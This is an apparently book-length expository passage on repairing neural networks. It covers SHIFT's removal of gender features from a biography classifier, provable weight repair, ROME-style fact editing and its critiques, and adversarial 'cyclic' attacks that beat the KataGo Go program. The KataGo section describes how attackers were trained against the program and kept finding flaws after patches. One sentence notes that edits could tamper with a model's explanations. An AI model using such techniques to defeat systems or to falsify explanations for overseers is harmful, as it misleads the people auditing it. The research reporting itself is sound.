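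$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(m; a; x) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m \big|_{\alpha a}\right)(0 - a), \qquad \alpha \in \left\{0, \tfrac{1}{N}, \dots, \tfrac{N-1}{N}\right\}$$

They summed each feature's effects over the tokens of each biography, averaged the sums over all biographies, and kept the features whose average effect exceeded a threshold in magnitude. This left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

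A person then judges whether each of these features is relevant to the task, based on the passages where it is strongest in a large collection of general text and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. This requires no further labelled biographies. In the first version of the paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) removed a feature that was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née". They kept another that was active on "RN" and "nurse". Many of the others responded to gendered pronouns or names. They judged 55 of the 67 Pythia features and 43 of the 46 Gemma features irrelevant.

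This step depends on people being able to interpret the features. Machine learning researchers interested in AI safety rated the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. The average rating was 81.5 for the features with the largest effects in the biographies task, 52.8 for random features, and 36.0 for single neurons chosen for their effects in the same task. People without that background might have given lower ratings.

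SHIFT sets the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs. Unlike projecting out a concept direction, this needs no labelled examples of the unwanted signal. But removing features can harm the classifier's legitimate abilities, so SHIFT has an optional final step, in which the researchers refit the logistic regression on the same male professors and female nurses, using activations from the model with the features removed.

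### Accuracy before and after the repair

The table gives accuracy on the balanced set in percent. A gender accuracy of 50 is ideal because it means the answers carry no information about gender. "Worst" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
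| Before repair | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Keyword method | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
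| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

After SHIFT and retraining, both classifiers matched the average accuracy of those trained on balanced data, and their accuracy on the worst group was within three percentage points. On Pythia, removing the features accounted for most of the gain. On Gemma, removing them eliminated nearly all the dependence on gender but raised profession accuracy only to 76 percent. Refitting the logistic regression raised it to 95 percent, so the activations must still have contained information about profession that the old logistic regression was no longer using properly.

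Retraining could have brought the bias back, since gender still predicted the labels as well as before. Caruana warned of a similar problem with patient records, where other attributes can carry the effect of a deleted one. But gender accuracy stayed within three points of chance after retraining.

The keyword method is the strongest competitor that uses no balanced data. It compares each biography's average activation with the model's activations for 20 hand-picked words, such as "hospital", "surgery", "tenure" and "dissertation", and trains a classifier on the 20 similarity scores. On Gemma, it did much better than SHIFT without retraining. SHIFT with retraining beat it by about five points on Gemma and ten on Pythia. This second comparison is fairer because the keyword method also trains a new classifier.

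The researchers also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Instead, they used the balanced data to pick the neurons with the most influence on gender answers, which gave this method an advantage over SHIFT. It still did worse than SHIFT on Pythia, and on Gemma it left the classifier worse than before the repair. According to Marks and colleagues, the neurons most involved in classifying gender are also useful for classifying profession.

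Choosing features with the balanced data was meant to show how well SHIFT could do with an ideal choice of features. On Pythia, it matched the average accuracy of the researchers' own choice but was 13 points less accurate for the worst group, so it is not a true upper limit. Removing random features had almost no effect, but this comparison is less informative than it looks because most features are inactive on most texts.

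### Scoring autoencoders by the repairs they allow

If a repair depends on how well an autoencoder separates gender from profession, the quality of the repair can serve as a test of the autoencoder. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated SHIFT for this purpose. They used a single autoencoder at the layer where the classifier reads its input, which makes a feature's effect easier to calculate:

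$$I = (d \cdot P)\,(\bar a_{\text{pos}} - \bar a_{\text{neg}})$$

Here, $d$ is the feature's direction, $P$ is the classifier's weights, and $\bar a_{\text{pos}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{neg}}$ are the feature's average strengths on texts with and without the concept. A feature scores high if its direction lines up with the classifier's weights and its average strength differs greatly between the two groups of texts.

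The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the human judge. It rated how closely a feature was related to each concept, based on the five passages on which the feature was strongest and the five words it promoted most. The model's agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. This agreement is only moderate, but using the judge made little difference to which autoencoders did well, as scores with and without it had a correlation of 0.81.

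Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made this one of eight tests in a public benchmark for autoencoders, under the name spurious correlation removal. The benchmark removes a fixed number of features, from 5 to 500, and the main results use 20. The 2024 paper defines the score as

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on the intended task, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the features have been removed, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that the repair closed the whole gap. With the Pythia results from the original experiment, $S = (88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 26.6/31.1$, or about 0.86. SHIFT without retraining gets only $8.3/27.3$, about 0.30, on Gemma,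 and the neuron procedure gets a negative score there.

Because the score uses average accuracy, it can hide differences in how well a repair works across groups. The features chosen by the researchers and those chosen with balanced data both scored 0.86 on Pythia, even though their accuracies for the worst group were 76.0 and 62.9 percent.

The benchmark covers more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, mostly for Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. On Gemma, the original design did worst at removing spurious correlations. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, did best, although it reproduced activations slightly less accurately than some other designs. Accurate reproduction, the usual training target, is therefore a poor guide to how well an autoencoder will remove spurious correlations. With most designs, autoencoders with more features did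 worse. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a larger autoencoder splits a concept like gender into many small features, so removing a few leaves the rest in place. On Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka design had no advantage, which they attribute to the smaller model representing the concepts less well.

The 2024 experiments also show how much the flaw depends on details of training. In the original work, the Gemma classifier relied mainly on gender. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on the same two groups, but it relied mainly on profession, with 86 percent accuracy on profession and 64 percent on gender. They therefore reversed the test, removing profession features to make the classifier do better on gender. When they trained it with large batches of examples, gender accuracy fell below 55 percent, which left almost no gender bias to repair. Someone with only the biased training data could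 not have seen this difference, because all of these classifiers could do well on that data.

### Removing the words instead

Gender is easy to detect in a biography because pronouns reveal it. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this makes the task too easy to be a real test of autoencoders. Of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues removed from Pythia, 10 belonged to the embedding, where the model has not yet combined information from different words. The post reports that removing only these 10 gave 85.6 percent accuracy, compared with 88.5 percent for all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84 percent, and accuracy for the worst group was 14 points lower than when only the 10 embedding features were removed. Karvonen and colleagues had found a similar result in 2024, with 86 percent from the embedding autoencoder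 alone. They also got 90 percent from a single autoencoder of a newer design at a late layer.

The post then tries a method without autoencoders. It deletes pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trains a new classifier on the same biased set. Using activations from Pythia's layer 1, the classifier reaches 93.7 percent accuracy overall and 89.2 percent for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. With a different language model, a classifier that uses only the embeddings reaches 92.7 percent, so most of the model's computation is unnecessary.

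This is a serious objection to using the result as evidence that autoencoders are needed, though the comparison is not entirely fair. At layer 4, which the original experiment used, deleting words gave only 86.5 percent, below the 93.1 percent for SHIFT with retraining. Choosing layer 1 because it works better would require balanced data. More importantly, someone has to know that gender is the problem before deleting gendered words. SHIFT is supposed to work without that knowledge, because a person who sees that many features respond to "she" can work out that gender is the problem.

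But the original experiment did not test this advantage properly. Marks and colleagues judged the features themselves, after building the training set so that gender would be misleading. A stricter test would give the features to people who had not been told about the bias, as Adebayo and colleagues did with explanations of image classifiers. The post does not call SHIFT a bad method, but it recommends tests on distinctions that no list of words can capture, such as whether a model that scores chatbot answers rewards correct ones or merely flattering ones.

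### Later work on larger models

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) uses Gemma-2-9B, which is more than four times the size of the larger model in the original work. It looks for bias in the language model itself, in tasks that link demographic groups with names, professions and levels of education. The aim is also harder, because the model should lose its stereotypes but still recognise demographic information. Removing features chosen by their estimated effect on the output reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model remained as good at recognising names. For education, removing features chosen by correlation worked better, and removing those chosen by estimated effect, the basis of SHIFT, made overall bias worse.

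*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tests a method called CircuitLasso on the same biographies. It needs fewer features than SHIFT and much less computing time, especially on large models. That makes the approach more practical, but the objection that the task is too easy still applies because the biographies are the same.

### What the person needed to understand

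To repair the classifier, Marks and colleagues needed to understand only the parts of the model that affected one particular decision. They inspected 67 features and decided which had nothing to do with being a professor or a nurse. They did not need to know how Pythia combines those features or what its many other features do. Their method can also map how features influence one another, but SHIFT uses only the list of features.

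Deciding what is relevant was easy here, since few people would accept "née" as evidence that someone is a nurse. A feature that responds to midwifery would be harder to judge, because it is evidence of a person's work but also correlates with gender. Marks and colleagues note that different people may label features differently. The task also had only two possible answers, and the models were small even when the work was published. Autoencoder features have been less useful in some other settings, and an attempt to use them to correct a language model's medical triage failed.

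SHIFT also cannot remove information that the autoencoders miss. In the 2024 version, they missed roughly 1 to 15 percent of the variance in Pythia's activations. This remainder can matter a great deal. In a separate experiment on matching verbs to their subjects, the researchers kept only the most influential parts of each model, and performance dropped severely when they also left out the remainders along the main path between layers. If the remainder contained information about gender, the person would have no feature to read or remove. The balanced biographies showed that little such information affected the repaired classifiers' answers, but in the situation for which SHIFT was designed, there would be no balanced examples to check against.

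## Fixing listed errors by changing weights

To repair the profession classifier, a person had to read features and judge which ones were irrelevant. Developers often have only a list of inputs that the model gets wrong and the right answer for each, and they want to change nothing else. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) start from such a list for SqueezeNet, a small image classifier with 727,626 weights. After they reduced it to nine classes, it correctly classified 93.6 percent of ordinary test photographs but only 18.6 percent of 752 unusual photographs of the same classes. The unusual photographs share no useful feature, so there was no artefact to remove.

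The obvious remedy is to fine-tune the model on the list, as the developers of a Go program did when they retrained it on a known losing pattern. But fine-tuning may not correct every listed error, and it can make correct answers wrong. Researchers have tried to improve on it in two ways. Provable repair turns the list into mathematical constraints and computes a change to the weights, without determining why the model was wrong. Factual editing, which applies to language models, first looks for where the model stores a fact.

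### Repair as a set of constraints

A repair specification is a list of inputs with limits on the model's output for each. A minimal repair is the smallest change to the weights that satisfies all of them:

$$\min_{\Delta} \lVert \Delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad A^x N_{\theta+\Delta}(x) \le b^x \ \text{ for every } x \in X$$

Here $X$ is the list, $\theta$ is the original weights, $\Delta$ is the change to them, and $N_{\theta+\Delta}(x)$ is the repaired model's output. Each row of $A^x$ and $b^x$ sets one limit on this output. For a classifier, the limits require the right class to score higher than every other class. The size $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ can be the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change. Keeping it small is meant to protect the model's other answers.

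The problem is hard because a weight's effect on the output changes abruptly whenever a unit inside the network switches on or off. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive, in which case the unit is on, and zero otherwise. Changing a weight that leads into a ReLU alters both the value it outputs and the set of network inputs for which it is on. As a result, repairing even one layer is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, an earlier method could repair only three inputs of an aircraft network after running for days.

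Their solution is to give the network two copies of its weights. The activation weights determine which units are on, and the value weights determine the numbers that pass through them. The copies start out identical, so the network behaves as before. The repair then changes only the value weights of one layer. For any given input, the same units stay on, and everything after the changed layer is multiplication and addition. The output therefore depends linearly on the change:

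$$N'(x) = N(x) + J^x \Delta$$

The matrix $J^x$ holds the rate at which each output changes with each value weight in the layer. The equation is exact, so the limits are linear in $\Delta$, and minimising the size of $\Delta$ becomes a linear program, a standard problem that software can solve efficiently. The solver either finds the smallest change or proves that no change to that layer's value weights will work.

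A simplified version of one of their examples can be solved by hand. A network has one input $x$, two units $a = \max(0, x)$ and $b = \max(0, x - 1)$, and output $y = b - a$. It outputs $-0.5$ at $x = 0.5$ and $-1$ at $x = 1.5$. The specification asks for an output between $-1$ and $-0.8$ at the first input and between $-0.2$ and $0$ at the second. The repair may change the weight from $x$ to $a$ by $p$, the weight from $x$ to $b$ by $q$, and the constant in $b$ by $r$. At $x = 0.5$ only $a$ is on, and at $x = 1.5$ both units are on, so the limits are:

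$$-1 \le -0.5 - 0.5p \le -0.8$$
$$-0.2 \le -1 - 1.5p + 1.5q + r \le 0$$

The first line requires $p$ to be between 0.6 and 1. The second requires $1.5q + r$ to be at least $0.8 + 1.5p$. Increasing $p$ raises this lower bound, so the best choice is $p = 0.6$, which leaves $1.5q + r \ge 1.7$. Changing $q$ has 1.5 times the effect of changing $r$ by the same amount, so the smallest total change has $r = 0$ and $q = 1.7/1.5 \approx 1.13$. That total is about 1.73, and the outputs become $-0.8$ and $-0.2$.

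An ordinary network with these new weights would fail because its unit $b$ would already be on at $x = 0.5$, making the output there about $-0.73$, which is outside the limits. The separate activation weights prevent this by keeping $b$ off until $x = 1$. But they also make the output jump at that point, from $-1.6$ just below to about $-0.47$ just above. The original network gave $-1$ on both sides.

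The same method can cover infinitely many inputs. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and its output is linear within each one. If the output is within the limits at the corners of a region, it is within them everywhere inside. The separate activation weights keep the regions fixed during the repair, so the method can repair a whole line or polygon of inputs by correcting the output at a finite list of corners.

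### A small change in weights can have large effects

In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) object that changing only a few weights, or changing weights only slightly, does not limit how much the network's behaviour changes. A single weight can affect the output for inputs far from the listed error, and a later repair can undo an earlier one. They also criticise the jumps in output that separate activation weights cause.

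Their alternative, REASSURE, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small patch network. In one of their examples, the output should stay between 0 and 2, but in one region the network computes $3x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which gives 2.6 at the input $(0.9, 0.9)$. A linear program finds the correction $-\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$, which lowers the output at that input to 1.7. A second part of the patch gradually reduces the correction to zero within a short distance outside the region, so the output has no jumps and stays exactly the same farther away. But similar errors in distant regions also remain, so someone has to find and list them.

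The smallest change in weights that corrects an error depends on which weights may be changed. In a toy network from *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021), correcting the output for one input requires a total change of 2.21 when only one layer is changed, and 2.11 when two layers are changed.

Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the second set of weights by adding constraints that keep every unit on or off as the solver's output formula requires for the listed inputs. The formula is then exact for an ordinary network. The constraints also rule out some repairs, so the method can fail even when a repair exists.

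### Results on images and aircraft

Sotoudeh and Thakur corrected SqueezeNet's classifications of all 752 photographs in under nine minutes. Accuracy on about 500 ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning the whole network took more than an hour and lowered that accuracy by 13 to 15 points. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried their method on ten layers and reported the layer with the smallest drop in accuracy on those same ordinary photographs, so the comparison somewhat favors their method.

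Their test on handwritten digits is less favourable to provable repair. A network with 88,010 weights classified 96.5 percent of clean digits correctly but 19.5 percent of foggy ones. The researchers drew 100 lines from clean images to foggy versions of them and required the repaired network to classify every point on each line correctly. Repairing the second layer raised accuracy on other foggy digits by 43 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean digits by 2.4. With a well-chosen learning rate, fine-tuning gained 60 points on foggy digits and lost 3.2 on clean ones, but with a different rate it gained 38 and lost 31. Fine-tuning could therefore correct more of the other foggy digits, but its results depended heavily on the settings, and it covered only sampled points on each line.

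The strongest case for a guarantee is the repair of an aircraft collision-avoidance network that violated a safety rule. Researchers repaired the network on ten flat slices of its five-dimensional input space, each containing infinitely many situations. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations outside those slices, and none of 5,466 previously correct answers became wrong. Fine-tuning corrected slightly more of the outside violations but made 650 correct answers wrong.

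A guarantee adds less than it may seem to when the list is finite, because anyone can run a fine-tuned model on the list and keep training until every answer is right. Unlike fine-tuning, the linear program finds the smallest change, covers whole regions of inputs and can prove that a layer has no repair. The proof is useful in practice, since two of SqueezeNet's ten layers had no repair that corrected the answers for all 752 photographs, and only the last layer of the aircraft network had a repair for the ten slices.

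In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur scaled the approach up to much larger image classifiers by changing only the last layer. Because that layer is linear, it needs no second set of weights. They also changed only the weights for classes on the list. This cut the solving time on one set of 700 images from nearly eight hours to about four minutes.

Each class on their list had 500 images, made from five photographs by adding fog, frost, snow or brightness at various strengths and rotating the results. They tested the repair on similar inputs using altered versions of 45 other photographs per class, and checked for side effects using the ordinary ImageNet test photographs of all 1,000 classes. The table covers a repair of 2,000 images from four classes. In each cell, the first figure is the gain on similar images and the second is the loss on ordinary photographs,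 both in percentage points.

| Network | Fine-tuning, all layers | Fine-tuning, last layer | Linear program | Fine-tuning, then linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/32 (transformer) | 24.7 / 76.8 | 53.4 / 0.2 | 43.8 / 0.0 | 49.1 / 0.1 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 36.2 / 81.5 | 54.3 / 0.3 | 44.8 / 0.0 | 50.0 / 0.0 |
| ResNet152 | not reported | 56.6 / 77.9 | 52.9 / 11.3 | 55.9 / 77.9 |
| VGG19 | not reported | 52.9 / 56.0 | 50.1 / 1.0 | 52.7 / 46.0 |

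Fine-tuning all layers destroyed nearly all of ViT-L/32's ability to classify ordinary photographs. The linear program had almost no side effects on the transformers, even with 10,000 images from 20 classes. In that test, it gained about 32 points on similar images. It did worse on ResNet152, an older convolutional network, and Nawas and colleagues have no theory of why.

Their tests also do not check for a likely side effect. If street signs were on the list, a repaired network might now mistake snowy pictures of other things for street signs. Neither test set would show this, because the similar images all belong to the repaired classes and the ordinary photographs have no added snow.

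### Guarantees for language models

In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repair BERT and DistilBERT, two language models used here to classify text. The two tasks are judging whether a film review is positive and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The listed errors are texts altered slightly to fool a model.

WARP changes the second-to-last layer, which has far more weights than the last. A nonlinear function follows this layer, so the effect of a weight change on the output is only approximately linear. WARP solves the problem using a linear approximation, updates the weights, recalculates the approximation and repeats until the actual model gets every listed input right. It also takes a second list of inputs on which the model must keep its current answers.

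In each of four tests, WARP corrected all the listed errors (47 to 108 per test) and kept all the protected answers (200 to 800 per test). But accuracy on ordinary texts outside the protected list fell from 98 or 99 percent to between 84 and 93 percent. Without a protected list, accuracy on ordinary texts fell to nearly zero.

The repairs generalized well on film reviews, where accuracy on new altered texts rose from about 23 percent to between 65 and 69 percent. On the other task, accuracy rose by less than ten points and stayed below 50 percent. Fine-tuning all layers also corrected every listed error, but did worse than the repairs on new altered texts in all four tests.

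Other work extends what a guarantee can cover. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) edits image classifiers and BERT so that their answers hold for all small changes to an input. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) seeks weight changes that satisfy a constraint even in the worst case within a permitted set.

The largest models in this group of studies are Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, with roughly one and two billion weights. Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), edited them on 100 or 200 sentences at a time. The edit guarantees that a measure of how much each word influences the answer will match that of a larger model within a set tolerance, but it doesn't guarantee the answer itself. Accuracy on film reviews changed by less than one point for Llama and rose by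 about two for Qwen. Tao and Thakur warn that someone could use the same technique to tamper with a model's explanations, which would mislead anyone relying on heatmaps to find a flaw.

### Tracing and editing a fact

Factual editing corrects a different kind of listed error, such as a language model naming the wrong city for a building. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first tried to find where a model stores such a fact, then edited it with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

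Their search method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the researchers save every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", which makes the right answer, Seattle, less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one activation from the normal run, at one layer and one word. The effect of that activation is

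$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

If the probability of Seattle is 0.8 in the normal run, 0.1 in the noisy run and 0.5 after restoring one activation, the effect of that activation is 0.4.

Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over about 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Much of this effect came from the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. They concluded that these parts act like a lookup table, in which a vector for the subject (the key) retrieves a vector of facts about it (the value).

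ROME rewrites one entry in this table. Let $W$ be the matrix that turns keys into values, $k_*$ the key for the subject, and $v_*$ a value that makes the model give the new answer. The researchers find $v_*$ by gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment that training uses. The new matrix is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises how keys vary in a large sample of ordinary text. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ cancels the fraction's denominator and leaves $\hat W k_* = v_*$, so the subject now retrieves the new value. The added matrix has rank one, meaning that it can shift outputs only along a single direction, $v_* - W k_*$. Dividing by $C$ makes the edit disturb typical keys as little as possible.

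The edit still changes the values for other keys that overlap with the edited one. Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_* = (1, 0)$. A subject with key $(0, 1)$ keeps its old value, but one with key $(0.6, 0.8)$ receives 60 percent of the shift. Like provable repair, ROME makes the smallest change that satisfies a constraint. But ROME's constraint applies to an internal vector, so it does not guarantee the model's answer.

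Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts one at a time. The new answer became more likely than the old one for every edited statement and for 96 percent of paraphrases. For related subjects that should not have changed, the true answer was still more likely in 75 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent before editing. Fine-tuning one layer made the new answer more likely for 88 percent of paraphrases, but the true answer remained more likely for only 40 percent of related subjects. Nawas and colleagues note that ROME edits one fact at a time and needs each fact expressed as a subject, a relation and an object. A successor, MEMIT, can insert thousands of facts together but needs the same format.

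### Tracing does not show where to edit

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model stores facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* Using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, they measured each fact's tracing effect at different layers and separately tried editing the fact at different layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact should be easiest to change in the layers where its tracing effect is largest.

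Within a given layer, the tracing effect had almost no relation to the success of the edit, and the correlation was sometimes slightly negative. The choice of layer alone explained about 95 percent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect for the particular fact raised this by only about 0.1 percentage point. Some layers were better places to edit, whatever the fact. The results were similar for MEMIT and for fine-tuning restricted to particular layers.

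One explanation could be that tracing and editing are different tasks, since tracing finds what restores a true answer and editing replaces that answer with a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried several other edits, including erasing a fact and making the model more confident in it. Tracing helped noticeably only when the subject remained noisy and the edit had to restore the right answer, which closely imitates tracing. Even then, it explained only about three percentage points more of the variation, far less than the choice of layer did.

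An edit can succeed away from the traced location because each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. A strong enough addition at one layer can override information from another. Similarly, provable repair could fix SqueezeNet's errors on all 752 photographs by changing any one of seven of its ten layers, so a successful repair in one of them is no evidence that the errors arose there.

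A repair that only has to produce a new answer therefore doesn't require locating the cause of the error. It is less clear that this applies to removing a flaw, because an edit can make the model give the new answer while leaving the old information in place, and a differently worded question might still bring it out. Marks and colleagues wanted the profession classifier to stop using gender altogether, so they had to find the features that carried it. Hase and colleagues' result also concerns only causal tracing, and a better method of locating facts might predict more accurately which edits will succeed. Their finding is strong evidence that a successful edit doesn't prove a method has found the right place.

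### What else should change

Provable repair treats changes to unlisted answers as damage. This is often wrong when the correction is to a fact. If a model learns that a person was born in Lisbon and not in Madrid, its answer about the person's country of birth should change too. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) compares editing to belief revision, the long-standing philosophical problem of how a rational person should adjust their beliefs after learning something new.

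Some consequences of an edit are only probable. Suppose 60 percent of people who attended a conservatory are musicians, compared with 5 percent of everyone else, and a model gives a 10 percent chance that Ana attended one. The model should then give a probability of $0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.105$ that she is a musician. If an edit raises the probability that she attended to 1, the probability that she is a musician should rise to 0.6. A test that requires all other answers to stay the same would count this correct change as a side effect.

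Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems with how researchers define and test model editing. A new fact may conflict with several old ones, and logic alone does not determine which to give up. Nobody can list every consequence of a fact, and it is hard to agree on how likely the uncertain ones are. It is also unclear whether a language model has beliefs of its own to revise, since it learns to imitate many writers who disagree.

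To get a standard for comparison, they trained a small language model on artificial text based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Because they controlled the statistics of the text, they could calculate the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would hold before and after learning a new fact. The edits taught the model the new statement but often failed to change its probabilities for related statements correctly. No such standard is available for real text, so the experiment shows the problem clearly but is less useful for estimating its size in large models.

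### Realistic tests and many edits

Edits may fail more often than early results suggested, even on the edited statement. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested edits on ordinary question-answering data and let the model write its answers freely. The success rate was 38.5 percent, compared with the 96.8 percent reported in earlier work. The main cause of the gap was a shortcut in earlier tests called teacher forcing. At each step, those tests gave the model the correct answer up to that point and asked only for the next token, so an early mistake could not cause later ones. They also stopped the model at the length of the correct answer, which hid anything false it might have added afterwards.

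Developers who correct errors as they find them will also make many edits in sequence. Yang and colleagues found that the methods they tested failed drastically after only 1,000 successive edits. ROME's formula suggests one reason: each edit slightly shifts the values for other keys, and these shifts accumulate. Provable repair can partly avoid this problem by keeping every earlier correction on the list and solving for all of them together, but the program grows with the list and may eventually have no solution.

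Newer methods restrict the direction of each edit. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) adjust the change so that it has no effect on a sample of keys the model should preserve. They report that this raises the performance of most ROME-type methods by an average of 36.7 percent. *CrispEdit* (2026) edits only along directions in which small changes to the weights hardly affect the model's general performance. Both approaches reduce accidental damage, but neither determines which other facts should change. A method that perfectly preserved the rest of the model's knowledge would also preserve statements that the new fact makes false.

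## A Go program with a known losing pattern

Tests of model editing mostly use questions chosen in advance. A board game allows a harder test, because an opponent can train against the repaired program and look for positions it still gets wrong. Researchers have done this several times with KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any human but loses to one odd pattern of stones that amateurs handle easily.

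In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 points. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group with two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

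KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits per move, and more visits make the program stronger. KataGo learned mainly through self-play, meaning games against itself.

### The ring

In the cyclic attack, the attacker starts a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties to capture the whole ring, which decides the game. A human amateur would prevent this by capturing the group inside, which has few liberties. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

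*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers found the attack in 2022 by training a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program could query KataGo's network but could not read its weights, and it learned only from its own moves. As it improved, the researchers had it play stronger versions of KataGo and let those versions search more.

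The researchers' first attacker won by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After they added a rule against early passing, this attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then trained another attacker against the patched program, and it learned to use the ring.

The new attacker won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo's June 2022 network with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. The attacker is not a good Go player, and amateurs beat it. People can also learn its method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 percent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without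 computer help.

### Training on hand-made positions

Once the flaw was well documented, KataGo's developers tried the obvious repair of training the program on cyclic attacks. From December 2022, they started 0.08 percent of the self-play games from positions in which such an attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent, as online players found other kinds of ring. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits per move.

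Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the repaired network, and it started winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained attackers against later versions of KataGo. Each row of the table pairs a version of KataGo with an attacker that the researchers trained against it. The last column gives the attacker's training compute, including any earlier training it built on, as a share of KataGo's.

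| KataGo version | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits (%) | Attacker's wins with more search (%) | Attacker's compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | 97 | 72 (10 million visits) | 10 |
| May 2023 | 47 | 17.5 (100,000 visits) | 13 |
| December 2023 | 65 | 27 (65,536 visits) | 13 |
| May 2024 | 75 | 56 (65,536 visits) | 9 |

The win rates since May 2023 show that more than a year of training on rings had not removed the flaw. Their rise does not mean that KataGo was getting worse, because the attackers differed in method and amount of training.

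The developers had also added positions from the December 2023 attackers to KataGo's training. The cyclic attacker from December won only 3 percent of games against the May 2024 version at 4,096 visits, down from 65 percent. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older attacker against the May 2024 version for another 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), less than 1 percent of what KataGo's own training had used. This produced the win rates in the last row. The new attacker used a larger, longer ring.

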